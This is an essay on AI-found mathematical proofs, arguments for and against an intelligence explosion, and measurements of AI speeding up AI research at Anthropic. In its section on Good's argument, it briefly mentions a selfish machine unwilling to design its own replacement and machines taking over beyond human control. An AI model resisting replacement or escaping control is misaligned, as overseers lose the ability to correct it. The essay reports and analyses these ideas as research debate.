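Quantum computers can solve some problems exponentially faster than ordinary computers, but the known examples rely on special structure in the problem. Around 1999 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson began to study whether exponential speedups are possible without such structure. In 2008 Aaronson and Andris Ambainis turned the question into a conjecture about polynomials that take a string of bits and return a number between 0 and 1. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies noticeably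 between inputs, then at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on the value.

The probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind, with degree at most twice the number of times the algorithm reads the input. An ordinary computer can read the most influential bit, then the most influential of those left, and so on, until the answer hardly depends on the rest. If there is always an influential bit to read, this takes relatively few reads on most inputs, so a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer.

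Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein released a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in 2019 but withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw (Aaronson, 2019, *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*). In November 2026, David Turturean of the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved it using a system that ran many copies of an unreleased Anthropic model. According to *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026), the copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, combined and tested them, and supervised one another. Turturean chose the problem and built the system.

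The system found a complete proof on the third day and later improved it twice, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz významné matematické domněnky o kvantových počítačích nalezen s pomocí AI* (2026). The proof builds on work by Shachar Lovett, Jiapeng Zhang and David Reimer, and its key new element is an inequality that comes from pairing strings of bits in a special way.

Specialists understood the proof quickly. Four days after the announcement, Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explained the argument in four steps and connected each to earlier research. They had seen the proof in advance and used Anthropic's public models to help them. On the same day, Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder (2026), in *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework*, gave a shorter proof that needs only a special case of Turturean's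 inequality. They showed that if a quantum algorithm needs Q reads to answer a yes-or-no question defined for every input, an ordinary algorithm can answer correctly on all but a fraction ε of inputs with Q⁶/ε² reads, up to a constant factor. This number can be large, but it grows far more slowly than an exponential.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. It is the conjecture that all the points where the zeta function equals zero lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The zeta function determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026, after about six weeks of work with Claude, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library confirmed the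 next day that it was correct.

Alpöge's letter in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge suggested combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting and found the right way to carry them over to the real problem, after which Claude "far outpaced" Alpöge.

The proof is based on one that Sergei Stepanov devised in the 1960s for a version of the hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov constructed a function with a zero repeated several times at each point to be counted. A polynomial can't have more zeros than its degree, so this limits the number of points. But repeated zeros are defined using derivatives, which whole numbers don't have. Claude proposed using a long chain of theta lifts, a known method for turning one highly symmetric function into another, with each link standing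 in for one repeated zero. Counting primes up to X requires a chain of √X links.

Terence Tao said in March that people prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because a proof should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (quoted in Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). According to Alpöge, the Riemann proof makes such a connection. It also seems more original than the October proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said the earlier proof combined many things that people had "toyed with", while the Riemann proof looked completely different at first glance (Hindustan Times, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*).

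Nobody, including Alpöge, understands all of it yet. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* reports that others soon cut the code to 300,000 lines and then to 76,000, and that some leading mathematicians are starting to understand it. At ten seconds a line, the original would take about 24 working years to read and the shortest version about five weeks, though the real difference is smaller because the shortest version is much denser.

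A mathematician working without AI may also have been close to a proof. Alessandro Masullo released an incomplete one on the same day, after nearly 12 years of work, according to *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026). His former supervisor, Brian Conrad, finds the 940-page draft credible, but Masullo acknowledges that it has serious flaws. If he can repair them, he will have shown that one person could solve the most famous of these open problems without AI.

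### Too hard, or too little attention?

Solving these problems required more or better thinking, but no new instruments or data. People might have failed to solve them earlier because the problems were too hard, however many people worked on them, or because they lacked the hours, persistence and breadth of knowledge.

The record before 2026 suggests that people could have solved many of these problems. If they solved nearly one in a hundred of the best-known problems each year, another 32 would have taken them about 35 years, so progress was slow but had not plateaued. The age of a problem is weak evidence that it was too hard for people. If each problem had a 1 percent chance of being solved each year, 40 percent would still be open after 90 years, and nearly a fifth after 167. These figures are rough, since the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis attracted far more effort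 than most, though there were far fewer mathematicians in the nineteenth century.

Less famous problems often lacked attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist Bloom who studied chips) collected Paul Erdős's open problems on a website. From January 2024 to August 2025, when AI could still contribute little, 111 of them moved from "open" to "solved", according to Quanta Magazine (2026). Mathematicians had solved some of these years earlier, but the website had not recorded the solutions. Listing the problems had made it easier to solve them or find existing solutions.

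Experts neglected some problems they cared about. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen describes proving a theorem in 2016 about how the chance of winning falls when players play many copies of a quantum game at once. Proving a stronger version remained one of Yuen's favourite problems, and Yuen always intended to return to it, but an OpenAI model solved it first.

Lack of time can't be the whole explanation, though. Timothy Gowers, who started the Polymath Project, twice spent considerable time on a problem that GPT-5.6 Pro then solved on its first attempt, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* (2026). And people had spent years on some of the October problems, far longer than the three hours of machine reasoning.

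Breadth of knowledge probably explains much of AI's success on these problems. A mathematician usually masters one or two areas, while a model has absorbed much of the literature in all of them, so it avoids the burden of knowledge that pushes people into teams. A person with unlimited time could also learn several fields, so this breadth doesn't show that the problems were beyond human minds.

The results are therefore much stronger evidence that human thinking was in short supply than that it had reached its limit. The Riemann proof is the best candidate for evidence of such a limit, because Claude seems to have found an idea that generations of excellent mathematicians had missed. But Masullo's draft and the size of the machine effort are reasons not to draw that conclusion yet.

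### Are some truths closed to human minds?

Philosophers disagree about whether any such limit exists. In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), Colin McGinn argues that every kind of mind can form some concepts and not others. Monkeys can understand things that rats can't, and people can understand things that monkeys can't. He thinks it would be strange if evolution had stopped at a mind that could understand everything. McGinn calls a truth "cognitively closed" to a mind that can't form the concepts needed to understand it, and thinks the link between brain and consciousness may be closed to us.

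The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that anyone can explain. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Any general-purpose computer can do what any other can, given enough time and memory.
2. A human brain with pen and paper is such a computer.
3. Understanding is a physical process, so a computer can carry it out.
4. A greater mind could therefore differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can extend both with tools.

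A follower of McGinn should object to the third step. A person who worked through a superintelligence's program by hand would be carrying out the process of understanding something, but might understand none of it, just as a clerk can follow a procedure without knowing what it is for. Deutsch's argument shows that people can compute anything explicable, but it does not clearly show that they can grasp it.

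The Aaronson–Ambainis proof fits Deutsch's view. Machines found it, but specialists could explain and shorten it almost at once, so people had lacked only the discovery. However, this is weak evidence against McGinn, because people had posed all of these problems and so already had the concepts to state them. Truths beyond our understanding might never appear on a list of open problems, because nobody would know how to ask about them.

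The Riemann proof is a better test, since mathematicians will now try to understand it. A proof that Lean accepts but that mathematicians still can't understand after decades of work would be evidence for McGinn. The Riemann proof's code is already over 200 times shorter than it was, which suggests that it was long mostly because it was clumsily written.

Explanation is also part of how Deutsch judges machine intelligence. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* (2025) reports that Deutsch agreed with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that a model would count as generally intelligent if it worked out a theory of quantum gravity and could explain how it did so. A correct proof that nobody can explain would not meet that standard.

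### Mathematics beyond proof

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that mathematics is more than proof, and many mathematicians agree. Jordana Cepelewicz of Quanta, quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026), says that people find new tools, connections and questions as they work on a problem, while AI models "just skip to the end". After the Navier–Stokes result, 28 Fields Medal winners warned in an open letter that using open problems to test models could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding.

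That fear is reasonable, but some AI proofs have already produced useful techniques. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Erdős about how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. The Decoder reports that within a week people had adapted its method to disprove another major conjecture. Others also found Turturean's inequality useful within days. It is too early to tell whether the hundreds of October papers contain many such techniques, because a lot of the papers are over 100 pages long.

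These results show that AI can invent ideas for reaching a goal, but there is far less evidence that it can choose goals worth pursuing. People posed the 4,000 problems in OpenAI's list. OpenAI's researchers selected the Euler equations as an easier problem to try first, and Alpöge chose the simplified setting that led to the Riemann proof.

Choosing questions may also be harder to teach. Lean can check a model's proof within hours, but it can take a century to find out whether a new concept was a good one. Patel discusses this problem with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson in the interview *Grant Sanderson*. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who recently conceded a bet about what AI could do in mathematics, still thinks models can't do some kinds of high-quality research, but Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* quotes him as expecting that to change before long.

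Building a theory in physics is another test of AI. In one early attempt, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens without getting a realistic quantum theory of gravity, according to Defector. This is weak evidence about what AI can do, because the Navier–Stokes effort used about 300 times as many tokens. Whether success in mathematics carries over to AI research is a separate question.

The best-known AI results of 2026 all answered questions that people had asked. If AI remains much better at answering questions than at asking them, a shortage of good questions could limit progress. Mathematicians usually find new conjectures while struggling with old ones, and some have stopped publishing theirs for fear that a company's bots will collect and solve them first. Machines could remove that limit by posing conjectures that mathematicians find worth years of work.

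## I. J. Good's ultraintelligent machine: the argument for an intelligence explosion

People can also ask AI to design better AI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on codebreaking and early computers, argued in the 1960s that a clever enough machine would do this and set off an intelligence explosion. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

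That goes well beyond the claim that technology will plateau without greater intelligence, and Good offered little support for it. James Barrat, in a book extract on Gizmodo, suggests that Good had the nuclear arms race, war and pollution in mind, and thought that only better thinking could solve them. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Nobody did, and humanity survived, so the claim was wrong if "early" meant before 2000. Good later suspected, in a 1998 autobiographical note that Barrat quotes, that "extinction" should replace "survival", because international competition would keep people from stopping the machines taking over.

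### From one clever machine to an explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". His argument for an explosion takes only a few lines, which amount to five steps:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The ultraintelligent machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
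4. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
5. The same is true of every later machine, so machine intelligence grows explosively.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often leave out that condition.

The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth is less secure. Good compared the machine with any one person, but thousands of people, drawing on decades of earlier work, would have designed it. The machine could be a better designer than each of them and still not match all of them together, though many copies of it might.

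The fifth step has a larger gap, because each machine might improve on the last by less and less. If the gains were 10 percent, then 5 percent, then 2.5 percent and so on, no machine would be more than about 21 percent better than the first. Or the gains might stay the same size but take longer each time. Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow was therefore too strong.

Good had reasons to expect large gains, at least at first. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) suggested that the hardest part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of a human baby would cost many times more, but going from there to a baby Newton would add only a small percentage to the cost. People could then educate the machine, teach it how it worked and ask it to design a larger and much cheaper one.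 He guessed this would happen in 1978. B. V. Bowden saw no point in building a machine as clever as a person when people could produce brains more cheaply. Good replied in the 1965 paper that doubling the cost of such a machine would probably make it ultraintelligent.

This is a reasonable argument that human ability is not a natural stopping point for machines, but it doesn't show that the second or tenth generation of machines would find improvements as easily as the first. Good allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling. In that case the main hope of an explosion would lie with specially bred people, who might find a way past it.

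### Chalmers's version and its defeaters

In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument so that critics could see exactly what they had to deny. He uses "AI" for machines at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for machines more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

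1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his conclusion is much more cautious than a forecast of an explosion in weeks.

The second premise, which Chalmers calls the extension premise, depends on how people first build AI. Some methods are easy to extend. If a learning program produces human-level AI, a better program or more training should produce something cleverer. Copying a human brain is harder to extend, because a more accurate copy would be no cleverer than the original. Chalmers expects that AI will come from an extendible method, or that AI from another method will help people find one. That seems likely, since today's AI comes from machine learning and developers have repeatedly improved it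 by extending their methods.

The third premise plays the same role as Good's fifth step. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis need not hold forever, because if each generation is 10 percent more capable than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold gain. Programming ability could also take the place of general intelligence in the thesis, if better programmers could build better programmers and programming ability correlated with the abilities people care about, such as doing science.

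Chalmers's main evidence for the thesis is that Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet he could design a computer while the average person could design nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single example from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than Turing but much less able to design intelligent systems. Both objections are sound, and Chalmers's example gives almost no support for the thesis when applied to later generations of machines.

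All three premises carry the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems. Chalmers lists several:

- disasters, such as a nuclear war;
- shortages of energy, money or other resources;
- a lack of desire to build more intelligent machines, among people or among the machines themselves;
- active prevention, for example by governments.

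Chalmers thinks the last two are the most likely. Good had already noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead. The condition makes the argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, because a worldwide ban on advanced AI would be consistent with the argument.

In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers reports a parody of Good's argument from a teacher in one of his audiences. A superteacher, in the parody, is someone who surpasses every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects one, because pupils' brains limit what teaching can achieve. Good's argument has the same form, so its form can't make an explosion likely. The likelihood depends on how much each improvement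 in AI helps with the next.

### How strong the loop has to be

In the idea production function, technology (A) grows at a rate of α × S^λ × A^(−β), where S is the effective number of researchers. Now let A be the level of AI technology, and suppose that AI systems do all the research on it. If a program becomes twice as efficient, the same computers can run twice as many copies, so S rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of S gives:

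growth rate of A = α × A^λ × A^(−β) = α × A^(λ−β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If they are equal, A grows at a constant percentage rate. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The feedback ratio, r, is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

In steady growth, technology (A) grows r times as fast as research effort (S), so r is the number of times technology doubles in the long run for each doubling of research effort. When r is above 1, doubling the number of AI researchers improves AI enough to more than double their number again.

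Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes a year. Each later doubling then takes 0.87 times as long as the one before if λ is 1.2, and 1.15 times as long if λ is 0.8.

| Researchers | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time to improve 1,000-fold | Total time to improve a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
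| AI, r = 1.2 | 0.87 years | 0.29 years | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |
| AI, r = 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| AI, r = 0.8 | 1.15 years | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
| A fixed number of people | 2 years | 512 years | about 1,000 years | about 1 million years |

If r is 0.8, progress never accelerates, so there is no explosion, but AI could still improve a thousandfold in 20 years instead of 1,000.

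A λ above 1 would be unusual, since researchers normally duplicate some of one another's work. So r is likely to exceed 1 only if β is well below 1. The pace depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.5, r is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last instead of 0.87.

When r is above 1, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite time, which is only 7.7 years in the first row of the table. Technology can't become infinite, so the formula must stop being accurate before then, at the latest when AI reaches a physical limit such as the energy available or the smallest possible size of a transistor. We therefore can't use the formula to predict how far AI would get. It implies only that growth would keep speeding up until something stopped it.

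Growth can also stop accelerating long before it reaches a physical limit. World population had been growing faster and faster when a 1960 model, mentioned by Thorstad, predicted that it would become infinite in 2026. Growth later slowed, mainly because people began to have fewer children, and the actual population is a little over 8 billion.

### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) tried to replace Good's "unquestionably" with the quantitative question of how much better at thinking an AI becomes when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He compares this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction's growth depended on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron led to. At an average of 1.0006, the reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction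 of the neutrons came out with a delay. Without the delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same average.

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that minds behave like uranium. His point is that a process can change character at a threshold, and that someone who only extrapolated the earlier trend would not see the change coming. He describes three possible outcomes:

- In a "fizzle", each gain in ability takes exponentially more work, so self-improvement soon peters out.
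- In a "combustion", AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy.
- In an "explosion", one AI improves its own software or gets hold of more computers, and becomes far more intelligent before anyone has to build a new chip factory.

Yudkowsky's evidence against a fizzle comes from human evolution. *Homo erectus* did not take ten times as long to evolve into *Homo sapiens* as *Australopithecus* had taken to evolve into *Homo erectus*. If each gain in intelligence had been far harder than the last, the later step should have been much slower. Brains also kept growing, although a larger brain needs more food and makes birth more dangerous. He infers that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful over time.

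This is fair evidence against very steep diminishing returns below the human level, but not above it. Selection for intelligence may also have been stronger at the later step, as our ancestors came to have more to learn from one another. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the evidence suffers from selection bias too, because no species able to ask the question would have evolved if the returns to intelligence had been poor.

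His argument about reinvestment is stronger. Farming, science and computers made people much more productive, but none of them let people enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the way their brains work. An AI could use its gains to improve itself in all three ways. This reinvestment replaces S with A in the formula, so the steady growth of the past doesn't rule out acceleration in the future, though the argument doesn't establish the size of r.

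### Hanson's objection: one machine or a whole economy

The economist Robin Hanson accepts that machines will probably surpass people at nearly every mental task, and that growth may then become much faster. He rejects what he calls a "local explosion", which he describes on his blog, Overcoming Bias, as a single project with a tiny share of the world's resources building a machine that goes, perhaps in weeks, from weaker than one person to able to take over the world. He finds it implausible that growth could be so uneven. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes him as saying that a small team would have to find one big innovation in the design of AI software that let it improve very quickly.

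Hanson argues from history that most innovations are tiny compared with the world economy, so its doubling time has stayed fairly steady for long periods, with rare shifts to a faster pace. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him as saying that the economy now doubles about every fifteen years, and that AI is the most likely cause of the next shift. According to Yudkowsky, he has predicted doubling times from a month to a year.

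The disagreement is partly about secrecy. Ideas spread between countries, which helps explain why the richest economy doesn't keep pulling further ahead. An AI company could try to keep its improvements secret, but the Navier–Stokes result suggests this can be hard, since rumours of a breakthrough were enough for OpenAI to start its own effort. Hanson is probably right that several organisations would advance together, unless one made a very large discovery that the others could not quickly copy.

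That would not prevent an intelligence explosion, because S can stand for all the world's AI researchers and A for the technology they share. Whether r is above 1 and whether one project gets all the benefit are separate questions. Hanson's objection matters most for who would hold power afterwards and how much warning people would get.

### Chollet's objection: minds depend on their surroundings

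François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, made a more basic objection in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants* quotes his summary. Chollet argues that intelligence is "situational" because a brain works as part of a system that includes a body, other people and a culture. He thinks our environment, not our brains, limits us now. He notes that people with exceptionally high IQs don't achieve exceptional power, and that someone just as gifted who lived 10,000 years ago would have had little to work with. It took a whole civilisation to develop AI, so he doubts that one AI could build a better one alone.

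Yudkowsky answered Chollet point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His most frequent reply is that Chollet's arguments would also show that people can't be much cleverer than chimpanzees, who depend on their surroundings too. He adds that differences between people are a poor guide to what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same size, speed and design.

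Yudkowsky's best example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind. In 2017 it learned the board game Go in three days, starting with only the rules, and surpassed everything people had learned about it over many centuries. So a single system can outdo what a civilisation has achieved, at least in some fields. But Go is an unusually favourable case because the program could play millions of games inside a computer and determine the winner of each immediately from the rules, whereas a drug developer can't simulate patients in that way.

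Chollet also argues that systems that improve themselves, including science, make steady or slowing progress in practice, because something else always becomes the bottleneck. Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially. They are using different measures and, as with chips and crops, the same history can look like acceleration in absolute terms and a slowdown in percentages.

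A thought experiment in the same reply brings the two closer together. It supposes that AI researchers could think 1,000 times as fast, but with computers no faster than today's. MIRI suggests that progress might then be only 50 times as fast, because the researchers would have to wait for their experiments. If 1,000 times as much thinking gives 50 times the progress, λ is about 0.57, and progress would accelerate only if β were below that. On this guess, the environment removes much of the benefit of faster thinking, as Chollet would expect, but not all of it.

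### Testing Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that growth could stay fast enough for long enough to produce machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He argues that this extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and gives four further reasons for doubt, all testable against the formula.

Thorstad argues that even mildly diminishing returns, compounded over many rounds, would slow an explosion. But the number of AI researchers also compounds. If λ is 1 and β is 0.2, then after 20 doublings each researcher contributes a sixteenth as much to the growth rate, but there are a million times as many researchers. Diminishing returns prevent acceleration only if β is greater than λ.

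One of Thorstad's main examples, the 18-fold fall in the productivity of chip research, supports the opposite conclusion. The β for chips is only 0.2, so r is about 5 if λ is 1. His examples from crops and medicine support his case better. For corn, r is around 0.2, and for the American economy as a whole, about 0.3. Chips would reach an r of 5 only if AI could also replace the equipment that research budgets pay for, and if factories could produce each new design without delay.

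Thorstad also found a mistake in Bostrom's 2014 book. In Bostrom's model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18 months. The model assumes that a constant amount of design work had doubled computing power every 18 months, which is equivalent to setting β at zero, but the amount of work had grown enormously. If β is 0.2, the figure for chips, intelligence still becomes infinite, after about 23 months. If β is 3, the figure for the whole economy, there is no explosion. The importance of the mistake therefore depends on whether AI research is more like chip research or research in general.

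**Bottlenecks.** Thorstad appeals to Amdahl's law, by which one slow step limits the whole process. This objection is stronger because it changes the formula itself. Suppose research depends equally on thinking and on a fixed supply of equipment, and more of one can partly make up for a lack of the other. Doubling the number of researchers then has only the effect that multiplying it by about 1.4 would have without the equipment limit, which halves λ. An r of 1.6 falls to 0.8, and the acceleration disappears. If thinking can't make up for equipment at all, extra researchers soon add nothing, and progress slows as it does with a fixed number of people.

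Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents find ways round bottlenecks, which is why the world economy has kept growing. That is true over decades, but people often got round a bottleneck by building something new, such as a railway or a power station. The more construction of this kind an intelligence explosion requires, the slower it will be.

One objection to an intelligence explosion is that hardware will reach physical limits. Thorstad notes that the smallest features of transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and that packing more transistors together produces a lot of heat. Some limit certainly exists, but the objection only works if the limit is close. With r at 1.2, a limit a thousand times above the starting level would still allow nearly six years of accelerating growth. MIRI makes a similar point using a supernova, whose temperature is finite but still extremely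 high.

Human brains are unlikely to be near the limit of intelligence. Good suggested in 1962 that our heads may be about as large as they can be without making us top-heavy. A computer can fill a building, and Good expected electronic parts to work about a million times as fast as neurons.

Thorstad cites a study by Neil Thompson and colleagues, which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the search for oil. If the effective number of AI researchers also grew only linearly, any β above zero would eventually outweigh the gains, and there would be no explosion.

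But the results depend partly on the scale used to measure performance. A lead of 400 rating points in chess means odds of about ten to one, so a steady rise in points means an exponential rise in the odds of beating the same opponent. More importantly, twice as much computing power can run twice as many copies of an AI researcher, even if it can't make any of them twice as clever. The parameter λ already accounts for work the copies duplicate. The objection therefore counts somewhat against Good's picture of ever-cleverer machines, but much less against an explosion driven by a growing population of AI researchers.

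Thorstad is right that Good, Chalmers and Bostrom did not show that growth would keep accelerating, but his objections don't show that it wouldn't. His most serious objection concerns bottlenecks, and its strength depends on what AI research needs besides thinking.

### Human progress need not be near a plateau

Good's argument does not depend on human progress being slow. When he first published it in 1962, he expected work on AI to grow exponentially for about the next eight years.

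An explosion is most likely in fields where people make progress most easily. With λ at 1 and β at 0.2, as for chips, people can keep growth steady by adding about 15 percent more researchers for each doubling of the technology. If AI researchers did the work and their numbers rose with the technology, progress would accelerate rapidly. With β at 3, as for the whole economy, people would need eight times as many researchers for each doubling. Progress would then slow down even with the growing number of AI researchers, and each doubling would take four times as long as the last. The AI researchers would still help a great deal, because with a fixed number of human researchers each doubling would take eight times as long as the last.

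## Anthropic and OpenAI: AI used to build better AI

Anthropic and OpenAI now use their models for much of the work of building the next ones, so outsiders can begin to measure the loop Good described. Its strength depends on what AI research needs besides thinking, which is mainly compute, the processing power used to train and run models and to test research ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

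Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

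METR had far more access than outsiders usually get. It saw test scores for unreleased models, records of compute and headcount, staff surveys, and forecasts for a future model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time people on the project and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but got free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

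The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one scale. Since October 2025 the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old pace, the past year's gains would have taken about two years. Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes new models that Anthropic had not released.

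Other reasonable ways of analysing the same scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two possible explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, which would make the later rise look too steep, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests.

The units are also a problem, as they were for computer chips. A point on the index has no natural meaning, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and Anthropic's models now get close to full marks on many of them. METR lists this as a reason it may have overestimated the acceleration, along with the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may also have underestimated the acceleration, because some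 growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months and the index has sometimes lagged behind what models can do in practice.

Anthropic had the right to remove anything non-public from METR's roughly 100-page report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the removals in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show competitors how to go faster. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and making models more capable.

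Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. One reason to trust it is that the evidence seems to have changed METR's mind. METR explains in its report that a large acceleration would be surprising, because returns diminish and progress depends on growing compute. Thezvi notes that the team had not expected such an acceleration. Team members still disagree, but most who worked on the project came to accept the estimate of about two.

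### When Anthropic crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets this threshold if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it had sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

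Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 said that AI had greatly sped up progress but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less definite. The private version's central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July may already have crossed the threshold, though it agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

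On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The announcement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's measurement.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

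METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. It thinks other causes contributed heavily when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that the compute used to train models did not start growing faster.

Compute for experiments is a separate input. In a post on LessWrong, Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers suddenly have many more ideas to test has a strong reason to give them more compute for testing. He uses a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

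software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here, labour includes the work of AI systems. If labour and research compute grew by the same factor, labour would account for only 55 percent of the acceleration, even if AI provided all the extra labour. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share was below half.

How to divide the credit between AI researchers and extra compute is partly a matter of definition, because Anthropic would have had less reason to buy the compute without AI researchers to use it. But the division matters for an intelligence explosion, because better software can supply more AI labour on the same machines, whereas more compute takes money, chips and electricity. If much of the acceleration came from extra compute, the feedback loop is weaker than the doubling suggests.

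The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist doubts that coding agents caused the acceleration. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, points out that OpenAI's models also started to improve about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. The cause then was probably a new method that used reinforcement learning to train models to reason step by step, rewarding them for correct answers. Anthropic's models did not speed up in 2024 but made a similar jump in late 2025. Since each company sped up once, Anthropic may have benefited from the same method a year later.

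This explains the timing well and fits METR's view that other causes mattered in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI's contribution has since grown, but most of the evidence for that judgement is secret. Continued measurement would help to tell the two explanations apart, because a new training method should produce one change of pace, while a loop in which better models do better research could produce several.

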